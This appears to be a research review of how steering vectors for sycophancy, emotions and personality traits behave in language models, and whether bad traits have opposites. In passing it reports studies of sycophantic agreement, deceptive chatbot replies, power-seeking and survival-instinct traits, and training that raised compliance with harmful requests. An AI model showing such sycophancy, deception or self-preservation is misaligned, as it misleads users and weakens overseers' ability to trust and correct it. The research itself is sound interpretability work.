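*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether steering a model against sycophancy also reduces its agreement with facts. On each of 25 topics, users made opposing claims to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in separate conversations. Some topics were matters of taste, such as whether cats are better than dogs, and others were matters of fact, such as whether the Earth is flat or round.

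Testing both sides helps distinguish sycophancy from a stable opinion. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but it disagreed about as often with the reversed claim, so its answers seem to reflect a stable opinion. Buchan classified a topic as sycophantic only if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, and seven topics qualified.

The steering vector was the mean difference from agreeing to disagreeing replies, taken at layer 8 just before each reply began. Adding it reduced agreement by 89% on the sycophantic topics and by 14% on established facts, both of which had started above 93%. The vector therefore affected agreement in general, but much more on some topics than on others. On Mistral-7B, steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful comparison.

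The main prompt told the model it was a friend having a casual conversation, and the model agreed on the sycophantic topics 93% of the time. It agreed 5% of the time under a neutral prompt and 2% when asked for an expert's honest assessment. Under the neutral prompt, steering at half strength lowered agreement with facts from 100% to 70%, even though there was hardly any sycophancy to remove. Under the casual prompt, the drop was only 3%. Buchan suggests that the casual prompt partly protected agreement with facts. However, in a separate test at the same strength, agreement with facts was 78% under the casual prompt, so the difference between the prompts is uncertain.

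Buchan also found that activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along different directions. The two sets of directions had an overlap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. The steering vector overlapped about equally with both sets, so it could not target either set alone. The difference may partly reflect subject matter, because the sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste.

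### Why the two studies need not conflict

Buchan compared agreement with disagreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues instead compared sycophantic agreement with everything else, including genuine agreement, so their vector could also contain a signal for falsehood.

A simple model with invented numbers reproduces the main results of both. Suppose a vector can push toward agreeing with the user and toward giving the right answer. The two pushes add up when the user is right, because they favor the same answer, but when the user is wrong they favor different answers, so the net push toward the user's answer is the agreement push minus the accuracy push.

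| Steering | Agreement push | Accuracy push | Net push when the user is right | Net push when the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward sycophantic agreement | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| Away from genuine agreement | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Away from agreement in general | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The top two rows match the selective effects that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, and the bottom row matches the general loss of agreement in Buchan's experiment. The model would also explain why agreement fell less for facts than for opinions in that experiment, because accuracy supports agreeing that the Earth is round but not that cats are better than dogs.

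The selective steering results therefore count against a single sycophancy axis, but they do not require a dedicated feature for sycophantic agreement, because an agreement axis and an accuracy axis would be enough to explain them. The way the replies were produced also suggests that a dedicated feature is unnecessary. The unsteered models almost never agreed with wrong claims, so the sycophantic replies used to derive the vectors must have been scripted. When the model reaches the end of "I think 18 − 12 = 5", its activations may mainly reflect that the statement is false.

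The depth of the steered layer may also matter. Buchan steered at an early layer, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement share a direction in early layers. In Qwen3-30B, their steering first had selective effects around layer 20.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

A model that never gives in to users may simply be stubborn. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared how models change their answers in response to pressure without evidence and in response to a note containing real evidence. The activation shifts in the two cases had cosines between 0.40 and 0.84 across four models and four datasets, which suggests a common signal for changing an answer.

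Part of that similarity could come from simply receiving a follow-up message, because Ma and colleagues measured both shifts from a conversation without one. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found that vectors for the presence of four kinds of pushback had cosines of 0.64 to 0.88 with one another. Yet the best direction for predicting whether the model would give in had an AUROC of only 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, withdrew a cosine of 0.785 between giving in and self-correction because shuffled labels produced values between 0.6 and 0.9.

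Steering experiments provide better evidence that giving in and self-correction are linked. When Lee steered Qwen3-4B toward keeping its answers, the share of right answers it abandoned under pushback fell from 6.1% to 0%, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. The model had to answer without reasoning in that test. When unsteered Qwen3-4B could write up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers after pushback, and a probe trained on self-correction no longer helped predict giving in once the model's confidence was taken into account. The two behaviors may therefore share a signal mainly when the model can't finish its reasoning.

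Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy in each of two open models. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. When the researchers selected weights again using only examples with reliable sources, about a third matched the original set. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave 70–85% overlap, so sycophancy and accepting reliable corrections seem to partly share a mechanism.

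Larger models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Opus 5 would score better on a test that counted only deference to users, but the test would not show that it also rejected more good corrections.

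### Skeptics, judges and devil's advocates

If sycophancy has an opposite pole, a role that involves questioning people is a natural candidate. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria et al., 2026) uses role vectors from a public library. Each vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its default assistant, so computing it requires no examples of sycophancy. For comparison, the paper also uses a vector that targets sycophancy directly, computed from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

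The vectors were tested on 300 philosophical questions on which the user had already given an opinion. The sycophancy score is the log probability of the answer that matches the user's opinion minus that of the other answer.

| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Score without steering | 1.01 | 3.00 |
| Change with the targeted vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Change with skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
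| Change with devil's advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Change with judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Average change with random vectors | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On average, the three roles had 68% of the targeted vector's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. Random vectors also had a considerable effect in Qwen, so part of the reduction there may come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

If the roles were the opposite of sycophancy, their vectors would have cosines near −1 with the sycophancy vector, but all the cosines were smaller than 0.17 in absolute value. In Gemma, the three critical roles reduced sycophancy even though their cosines were zero or positive. In Qwen, the cosines were negative but no larger than about 0.11 in magnitude. Because the role vectors and the targeted vector had the same steering strength, at most about 11% of each role's push was along the sycophancy axis.

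Kelkar and colleagues caution that a small component can have a large effect in later layers, so low cosines do not prove that the roles work through separate mechanisms. The role vectors came from open-ended replies, while the targeted vector came from multiple-choice questions. This difference in format could by itself have brought the cosines closer to zero.

The other roles are further evidence against treating critical and conformist roles as two ends of one axis. In Gemma, steering toward the peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator roles changed the score by only −0.05 to +0.10. Qwen was not a fair test of these roles because it was already very sycophantic and the researchers steered two of the vectors away from the role. In Gemma, the judge vector was closer to the peacekeeper vector (cosine 0.65) than to the skeptic or devil's advocate vectors. The scientist and contrarian vectors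 reduced sycophancy in both models, but in Qwen only when the researchers steered away from those roles.

Making Qwen less agreeable about opinions did not make it visibly worse on facts. With either the skeptic or the judge vector, it gave the correct fact for all eight true claims and all eight false ones. This test is too small to rule out a modest loss. If steering made 14% of replies to true claims wrong, a test with eight true claims would still show no errors about 30% of the time.

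### A mixture of personality traits

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, propose that sycophancy is a combination of traits. They use HEXACO, a model of human personality with six broad traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. Each has narrower components. One of their proposed mixtures is

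sycophancy = flexibility + sentimentality − inquisitiveness

Reversing this mixture would describe someone who is stubborn, emotionally detached and curious, but not necessarily honest. Another mixture adds social self-esteem and patience and subtracts modesty, so its reverse would be a modest, impatient person with low social self-esteem. If sycophancy can arise from several mixtures of traits, it has several opposites.

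The evidence so far comes from cosine similarities between a sycophancy vector and vectors for the six broad traits, in four models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Sycophancy was most similar to extraversion and notably similar to honesty-humility, but had little similarity to openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. This gives little support to the first mixture, because sentimentality is part of emotionality and inquisitiveness is part of openness. However, vectors for the broad traits could miss these narrower components.

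The similarity to honesty-humility is also surprising, since flattering others to get what you want is a sign of a low score on that trait in HEXACO. Jain and colleagues suggest that modesty may explain the similarity. They planned to add or remove these mixtures and measure the effect on sycophancy, but had not yet run the experiments.

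## Do whole sets of emotions and character traits line up as opposites?

In the language models studied so far, pleasant and unpleasant emotions tend to point in opposite directions, but this contrast accounts for only about a quarter of the variation among emotions. Whether opposite character traits line up this way depends on how researchers obtain the vectors. Opposed prompts produce strongly opposed vectors, while fine-tuning a model on one trait at a time produces vectors that all point partly the same way. Much of this difference, but not all of it, comes from what researchers subtract when they compute the vectors.

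### 171 emotions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, and averaged its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average over all emotions from each emotion's average. They also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral transcripts, because these could change the emotion scores for reasons unrelated to emotion.

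Similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had similar vectors. Emotions of opposite valence (pleasantness), such as joy and sadness, had vectors with negative cosine similarity. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, and then further directions at right angles to it. The first component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appear in an older study of human ratings, positions on this component correlated with rated pleasantness at 0.81. The second component explained 15% of the variance and correlated with rated arousal at 0.66.

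Centering the vectors for 171 emotions on their mean gives an average pair a cosine of only about −0.006, so centering alone can't produce a strong opposition between joy and sadness. But it does mean that each emotion is measured from the average emotion instead of from neutral text. Joyful and sad stories may share much that neutral stories lack, so their vectors could have a positive cosine when measured from neutral text, as Kuli's angry and happy vectors did in a speech model. The match with human ratings is better evidence, because centering alone doesn't make pleasantness the largest axis.

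The variance figures give a rough estimate of how opposed two emotions should be. Suppose joy and sadness are at opposite ends of the first component, valence, with 26% of each vector's squared length there, and are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine would be −0.26. Joy is also more energized than sadness, so if they were opposed on the second component too, with 15% of squared length there, the cosine would fall to −0.26 − 0.15 = −0.41. Joy and anger differ in valence but are both energized, so their cosine would be −0.26 + 0.15 = −0.11. Emotions at the extremes of an axis can be more opposed than this, but most of a typical emotion's vector is unrelated to valence.

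The words that each vector makes less likely also don't form neat pairs of opposites. The five tokens that the happy vector suppresses most include "silence", "anger" and "angry", but no word for sadness. The sad vector suppresses "excited" and "excitement", and the calm vector suppresses swear words and "desperate".

### What "not happy" does to the happiness score

A person who is not happy is not necessarily sad. Sofroniew and colleagues tested how Claude handles denial by comparing users who said they felt an emotion with users who said they did not. They scored each statement by projecting Claude's activations onto that emotion's vector.

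In early layers, the emotion word produced a similar positive score whether the emotion was affirmed or denied. By the late layers, the score had dropped to near zero for the denied emotion but was still strongly positive for the affirmed one. The late layers therefore seem to represent "not happy" as an absence of happiness. If the model treated it as "sad", and sadness were a negative amount of happiness, the score should have fallen below zero.

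This result fits both a signed axis and two separate features, because text that shows neither emotion would score zero under either. Scoring the same sentences for sadness would help distinguish the two explanations. People often say "I'm not happy" to complain, so the sadness score might rise. On a signed axis, the happiness score would then have to fall below zero, but with separate features it could stay at zero. Reporting pleasant and unpleasant emotions separately would also help, since "not sad" hardly suggests joy. Scoring a neutral sentence in the same format would show whether neutral text scores zero on these vectors.

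Opposite emotions in the same text need not cancel out when they belong to different people. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people felt different emotions. When the text later mentioned one of them again, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, and the other person's emotion stayed low. They also found a representation of "deflected" emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally provoke anger. A single axis from calm to angry could not represent such a character separately. Neither finding shows whether the model can represent one person as happy and sad at once.

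### Where valence appears in open models

The contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions does not require assistant training. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, using 205,200 new stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component explained 26.7% of the variance, almost the same as in Claude, and its correlation with rated pleasantness was 0.72. With only 45 emotions, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation is 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference from Claude's 0.81 could be chance.

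Some of the pattern comes from vocabulary alone. Hollowell also computed emotion vectors from the static word embeddings that the model looks up before its first layer runs. In these vectors, "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the first component had a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness. Part of the opposition between joy and sadness may therefore reflect the different words in joyful and sad stories.

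The second axis was less stable. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal no longer matched the second component in about two-thirds of the sets. As with the PANAS questionnaire, the choice of words partly determines which axes appear.

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found in two smaller models that the depth at which valence appears also varies. The correlations below are between the first component and human ratings of pleasantness, and are only roughly comparable because the two studies used different sets of ratings.

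| Model | Layers | Where the correlation is high | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 46 | moderate early, high in layers 27–43 | 0.75 at layer 34 |
| Apertus-8B | 32 | near zero until about layer 17, above 0.60 by layer 21 | 0.76 at layer 31 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 42 | high early, near zero by layer 18 with one set of stories | 0.83 at layer 16 |

In Gemma-4-E4B, the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little while the correlation fell sharply. The model probably still distinguished pleasant from unpleasant emotions, but other differences had become larger. Even where valence was easy to find, its direction often changed from layer to layer. When Apertus-8B read its own stories, the absolute cosine between valence directions at different layers never exceeded 0.49. Some of this instability may be noise, because Van der Ben and colleagues used only nine stories per emotion,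 compared with 1,200 in the studies of Claude and Gemma 2.

### Character traits from opposed prompts

Many personality studies can't test whether a trait's two poles are opposites, because they compute one vector for both. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses a single vector from one pole to the other for each of 385 traits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) does the same for the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

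Such vectors can still show how different traits relate. In the four models for which Bhandari and colleagues give figures, three components accounted for 93% to 96% of the variance among the five trait directions. If the five directions were unrelated and equal in length, three components would account for at most 75%, so the traits overlap.

*PERSONA* computes a separate vector for each of the ten poles of the Big Five, such as outgoing and solitary. Each vector contrasts replies to prompts that elicit the pole with replies to prompts that suppress it. The strongly negative cosines that *PERSONA* reports for opposite poles largely result from this method, because a model told not to be outgoing will probably sound solitary.

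The cosines between poles of different traits are more informative. The cosine between calm and careless was −0.71, although they are not antonyms, and the cosine between calm and dependable was +0.75. If unrelated traits can be this strongly opposed or aligned, a negative cosine between outgoing and solitary is weak evidence of a dedicated axis between them.

A likely reason is that calm and dependable both describe a typical AI assistant, while careless does not. Before steering, the model in this study scored 96 out of 100 for calm, 94 for dependable and 3 for careless. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found that the personas a model can adopt differ most in how closely they resemble the assistant. They computed vectors for 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, subtracted the average role, and located the model's default persona among them.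 The default was only 3% of the way from one end of the first component, along which the roles vary most, but at least 27% from either end of each of the next nine.

Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits. The first component ran from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. It evidently separates typical assistant behavior from everything else, good or bad, because the traits least similar to the default persona also included poetic and romantic in Gemma and goofy in Qwen. A researcher could test whether calm and nervous are opposites apart from this component by removing it and checking whether they are still more opposed than calm and careless.

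*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), a smaller survey, found a similar pattern. The vectors for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) tended to have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern was strongest in Gemma and weakest in Qwen. Confidence is not the opposite of honesty or helpfulness, so its grouping with sycophancy and power-seeking also suggests a broad contrast between kinds of persona.

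Average cosines can hide these patterns because strong positive and negative values can cancel out. *Persona Non Grata* reports an average cosine of only about 0.09 between Big Five vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.08 in Gemma-3-27B. These low averages do not show that the traits are independent.

Psychological theory also doesn't reliably predict which vectors will be opposed. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for the introverted and extroverted forms of Carl Jung's four mental functions (thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition). In three models, the two forms of thinking were close together and pointed away from the two forms of feeling. For sensing and intuition, the introverted form pointed away from the extroverted form of the same function. These patterns come from two-dimensional plots of only eight vectors, and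 Zai and colleagues acknowledge that Jung's scheme lacks the validation of the Big Five.

### Character traits from fine-tuning

Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned 24 models and found no opposed vectors. The cosine between activation shifts was positive for all 276 pairs of models, partly because the shifts shared a drift, which made up 52% of each shift's length at layer 31.

We can estimate how much opposition this drift might hide. If it makes up 52% of the length of both shifts in a pair, it makes up 0.52², or 27%, of their squared length. Two shifts with nothing else in common would have a cosine of 0.27. If their remaining parts were exact opposites, the cosine would be 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46. The lowest cosine for any pair was well above that, at 0.09. It would correspond to a cosine of about −0.25 between the remaining parts.

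Even without the drift, pairs that looked opposite in behavior were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs (p = 0.68). Hunter and colleagues also sorted the traits into six groups by how they varied together in behavior. Only one group, empathy, reappeared as an axis in the activations more clearly than expected by chance.

This is weaker evidence against signed axes than it appears, because the pairs were not antonyms. A statistical analysis of the models' behavior selected them, and in two of the pairs, honesty and humility was paired with utilitarian ethics, and self-preservation with effort. Dishonesty was not among the 24 traits, so the experiment could not show whether training toward honesty and training toward dishonesty move activations in opposite directions. The experiment also used an earlier set of traits and an older model than the study's main experiments.

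The source of the shared drift is unclear. In the main experiments, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on almost any trait made it behave more like its base model, as if this had undone part of its assistant training. That can't explain the drift in activations, because the 24 models that showed it started from a base model. That drift may instead come from all 24 learning to answer questions in the same style.

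*Personality Vector* (2025) found a similar overlap in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Subtracting the change for a high level of a trait lowered the model's score on that trait, and subtracting the change for a low level raised it, so the changes did capture the intended trait. But after the subtraction, the models also began to add disclaimers such as "As an AI, I do not have feelings". Each change seems to have included general conversational habits, and subtracting it removed some of them.

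### One-way effects in behavior

In their main experiments, Hunter and colleagues measured behavior in three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They pushed each model toward one trait at a time, using prompts, examples or two kinds of training, and then scored it on all 24 traits. They also ran a factor analysis of 19 traits, a method for identifying groups of traits that rise and fall together, and found the same three factors in all three models.

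| Factor | High end | Low end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking, sycophancy | none |
| 2 | agreeableness, care for the user, care for animals | punitiveness, spitefulness, neuroticism |
| 3 | honesty and humility, cooperation, rule-based ethics | utilitarian ethics, but only weakly |

Only the second factor clearly has opposed traits at its two ends. Narcissism and honesty-humility belong to different factors, although they correlate at about −0.40 in people.

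If two traits are opposite ends of a single axis, training a model toward either one should lower the other. Based on human psychology, the researchers predicted that training toward honesty and humility would lower narcissism by 0.60 standardized units, and that training toward narcissism would lower honesty and humility by the same amount. The first effect was almost exactly as predicted (0.59), but the second was only 0.08. Training toward power-seeking lowered honesty and humility by just 0.04.

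The two figures may not cover the same models. Honesty training did not noticeably raise honesty in Qwen3.5-9B, and Hunter and colleagues excluded failed runs, so the 0.59 probably comes from the other two models. But this would not explain the missing effect of narcissism training, because a model that is already honest can still become much less honest. The demonstrations may be responsible instead, since a humble answer leaves little room for boasting while a boastful answer need not contain any lies.

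Such asymmetry was common when models were trained on examples to copy. Forecasts that assumed symmetric effects had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with the actual effects. With reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for showing a trait, the correlation was 0.56. Whether two traits behave as opposites can therefore depend on the training method.

Training toward good traits sometimes strengthened bad ones. Training toward cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and lowered agreeableness by 0.52. Training toward virtue ethics raised spitefulness by 0.56.

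Vectors that point in dissimilar directions can also have similar effects on behavior. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) examined vectors for autonomy, tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No two of the five had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering with them moved behavior along one shared axis, from less to more independent action. Later layers can evidently turn unrelated changes in activations into similar behavior.

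### How much do the methods explain?

Much of the contrast between the surveys comes from how each one treats activity that all its vectors share.

| Survey | How it computes each vector | Shared activity | Cosines between supposed opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | one emotion minus the average emotion | removed | negative |
| *PERSONA* | replies showing a pole minus replies suppressing it | removed | strongly negative |
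| Hunter and colleagues | fine-tuned model minus original model | kept | positive |
| Hunter and colleagues, without the drift | the same shift with the drift removed | removed | like those of random pairs |

The first three rows could all describe the same underlying structure, because a large shared component can hide an opposition. The last row needs another explanation, since removing the drift revealed no opposition.

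The simplest explanation is the choice of pairs, since joy and sadness are opposites in ordinary language but self-preservation and effort are not. Sofroniew and colleagues also recorded activations while the model read stories full of the emotion, whereas Hunter and colleagues used neutral prompts, which may give a model trained to be narcissistic little occasion to show it. Hunter and colleagues did only one training run per trait, so we don't know how much of each shift would reappear in a second run. If little would, noise would pull the cosines between real opposites toward zero. Finally, emotions may have a signed axis in language models and character traits may not, but no study has measured both in the same way.

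Hunter and colleagues already have most of what they need for a better comparison. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned models toward both poles of seven traits and trained other copies on answers chosen to show no particular trait. Measuring each pole's activation shift from these neutral copies, instead of from the original model, would remove the general effects of fine-tuning without forcing the poles to come out as opposites. For emotions, the equivalent would be to have Claude write neutral stories on the same 100 topics and measure joy and sadness relative to those.

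## Does steering away from a bad trait produce the good one?

Subtracting a bad trait's vector is guaranteed to add the good trait only if the two traits are opposite ends of one axis. In experiments, the result depends largely on how the model behaved before steering. Steering can turn bad answers into good ones, but the same vector can make good answers worse, and it has little effect on a model that already behaves well. Steering Claude away from warm emotions makes it less sycophantic but harsher.

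### Three operations

An engineer could use trait vectors in three ways to try to make the car dealer's chatbot honest. Let *x* be the current activation relative to neutral text, and let *d* and *h* be the average shifts from neutral for deceptive and honest replies.

- subtract the bad trait: *x* − *d*
- remove the component along it: *x* − (*d* · *x*/|*d*|²)*d*
- add the opposite trait: *x* + *h*

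Subtraction and addition move every activation by the same amount, while removal takes away only as much of *d* as the activation contains. The table shows the results of applying all three to the coordinates from the opening section.

| Hypothesis | Reply | Start | Subtract *d* | Remove *d* | Add *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed axis | deceptive | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
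| | neutral | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| | honest | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Two unrelated directions | deceptive | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| | neutral | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| | honest | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Partly opposed, with a shared component | deceptive | (−1, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| | neutral | (0, 0) | (1, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
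| | honest | (1, 0.5) | (2, 0) | (0.4, 0.8) | (2, 1) |

If honesty and deception are opposite ends of one axis, subtracting deception is the same operation as adding honesty. Subtracting just enough to cancel the deception in a reply makes it neutral, and subtracting twice as much makes it honest. Removing the axis altogether is a poor choice in this case because it also makes honest replies neutral.

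If honesty and deception are two unrelated directions, removing the deception direction doesn't harm honest replies, but it doesn't make deceptive ones honest either. Subtracting it moves a neutral reply to (0, −1), which would mean less than no deception. If deception is a feature that is either absent or present to some degree, the model never produces this activation without steering, and the effect depends on how later layers process it. The negative value might have no effect, or it might suppress words associated with deception without supplying the missing fact. A large enough push could also garble the text. Adding honesty to a deceptive reply gives (1, 1), a reply that shows both traits.

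When the traits are partly opposed, removing *d* from an honest reply lowers its honesty coordinate from 1 to 0.4, because *d* has a negative honesty component.

If there are several kinds of deception, the result also depends on which kind the vector came from. The direction for invented records is (−1, 0), and feigned ignorance is at (0, 1). Removing that direction leaves feigned ignorance where it is, but subtracting it moves feigned ignorance to (1, 1), the position of a reply that states one fact and hides another.

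Many steering studies instead use the bipolar vector *h* − *d*, the average honest activation minus the average deceptive one. Adding it to the average deceptive activation always gives the average honest one, since *d* + (*h* − *d*) = *h*. This holds whether or not the traits share an axis, so successfully steering bad examples can't show that two traits are opposites. Steering neutral or already good examples is more informative.

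### Damage to answers that were already good

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that the mean-difference vector is the best single shift for turning bad examples into good ones. Let *D*ᵢ be the good activation minus the bad one for pair *i*, and let *D̄* be the average of these differences. If we add *v* to every bad activation, the average squared distance from its good partner is

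average of |*D*ᵢ − *v*|² = |*D̄* − *v*|² + average of |*D*ᵢ − *D̄*|²

The last term does not depend on *v*, so the best choice is *v* = *D̄*. But this calculation leaves out the effect of *v* on activations that were already good.

Im and Li tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using two-option questions about seven behaviors. "Good" means the model already favored the answer showing the target behavior. Some target behaviors were undesirable, such as seeking wealth. The table shows four of the seven behaviors.

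| Target behavior | Probability of target answer after adding the vector | After subtracting it | Effect of adding it where the model already favored the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 86% | 24% | −44 points |
| Refusal | 88% | 23% | −34 points |
| Survival instinct | 62% | 22% | −53 points |
| Wealth seeking | 64% | 28% | −24 points |

For all seven behaviors, adding the mean-difference vector lowered the probability of the target answer on questions where the model already favored it. The vector still had the best overall results of the four methods tested, so it must have greatly improved the answers to the other questions.

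A signed axis does not predict this, because pushing an honest reply further toward honesty should not make it deceptive. The reversal is especially clear in the first three rows. Even if the model had started at 100% on the questions it first got right, those questions would have ended below the overall average. If Im and Li used the same steering strength in both analyses, the questions it first got wrong must therefore have ended above the ones it first got right. Pushing both groups equally along one axis would not change their order.

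The answer format may be responsible. The example pairs ended in an answer letter, so the vector could have encoded a preference for one letter. If the model tended to choose A and the vector pushed it toward B, right answers would become wrong and wrong ones right, regardless of how the model represents the trait.

When a question has only two options, losing a trait looks the same as gaining its opposite. In open-ended answers, scores differed by only 0.2 to 2.7 points on a 10-point scale between adding and subtracting the mean-difference vector. Im and Li conclude that engineers should apply steering vectors more selectively.

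### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced an automated way to compute a trait vector from a short description. *PERSONA* used it for its Big Five vectors:

1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts that encourage or suppress the trait, 40 questions and a scoring guide.
2. The target model answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt.
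3. The researchers compute the mean-difference vector between the two sets of answers.
4. They add the resulting vector, multiplied by a strength α, at the layer where it works best. A negative α subtracts the trait.

The "suppress" prompt for "consistent", which means preferring tradition and routine, is an instruction to favor novel and unconventional ideas. Subtracting the resulting bipolar vector should therefore push the model toward novelty even if it represents novelty and tradition separately.

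A language model scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for each trait. On a sample of 200 answers, its scores agreed well with those of three human experts (average correlation 0.91).

| Trait steered and scored | α = −1 | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
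| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 |

The model was already dependable, calm and compassionate, so adding those traits had little effect on its scores. Subtracting carelessness or self-interest also had little effect, because the model showed almost none of either. Researchers would have to start with a model that shows a bad trait to find out whether subtracting it produces the good one.

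Calm and nervous look most like a single axis. Subtracting calm lowered the calm score by 41 points, and adding nervousness raised the nervous score by 33. Compassion and self-interest fit a single axis less well, since subtracting compassion lowered the compassion score by 19 points but adding self-interest raised the self-interest score by only 5. *PERSONA* attributes the weak effect to safety training that suppresses selfish behavior. But in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same method produced an antagonism score of 4.75 out of 5, so the suppression may be specific to one model or to one description of the trait.

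These scores can't settle the question because the table reports each vector's effect only on its own trait. The vectors may also differ in length. A better test would subtract the compassion vector and score the resulting answers for self-interest. *PERSONA* measured how steering one trait affected another for traits that are not opposites. Adding the nervousness vector at α = 2 raised the carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2, while changing compassion barely affected how outgoing the model was.

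Personality steering also affected safety. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of a set of harmful prompts. Adding inventiveness raised the rate to 29.8%, and adding its opposite, consistency, lowered it to 20.5%. These effects were nearly symmetric, but the effects of other pairs were not. For example, carelessness raised the rate to 29.1%, while its opposite, dependability, left it almost unchanged at 24.9%, perhaps because the model was already about as dependable as it could be.

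Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found the same limit on a larger scale. They added vectors for 53 traits to Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourceful and ethical, were already strong in both models, and steering raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 and 2.4 points, respectively. Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy gained the most. Part of this contrast is a ceiling effect, since a trait that starts at 95 can't gain more than 5 points. Zeng and colleagues did not test subtracting the vectors.

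An engineer needs examples of a bad trait to compute its vector, but gpt-oss-20b refused when asked to be evil. The standard method therefore had no examples to average, so Zeng and colleagues took the vector from a fine-tuned version of the model.

### Filters that strengthen both poles

Another way to steer is with a conceptor, a soft filter that keeps several directions instead of one. To build it, researchers collect activations from texts about a concept and find the main directions along which they vary. The filter then multiplies the activation's coordinate along each direction by a gain between 0 and 1:

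gain = *r*/(*r* + λ)

Here *r* is the average squared size of the activations along that direction, and λ controls how strict the filter is. With λ = 0.01, a direction with *r* = 1 keeps 99% of its value, one with *r* = 0.01 keeps half, and one with *r* = 0.001 keeps 9%.

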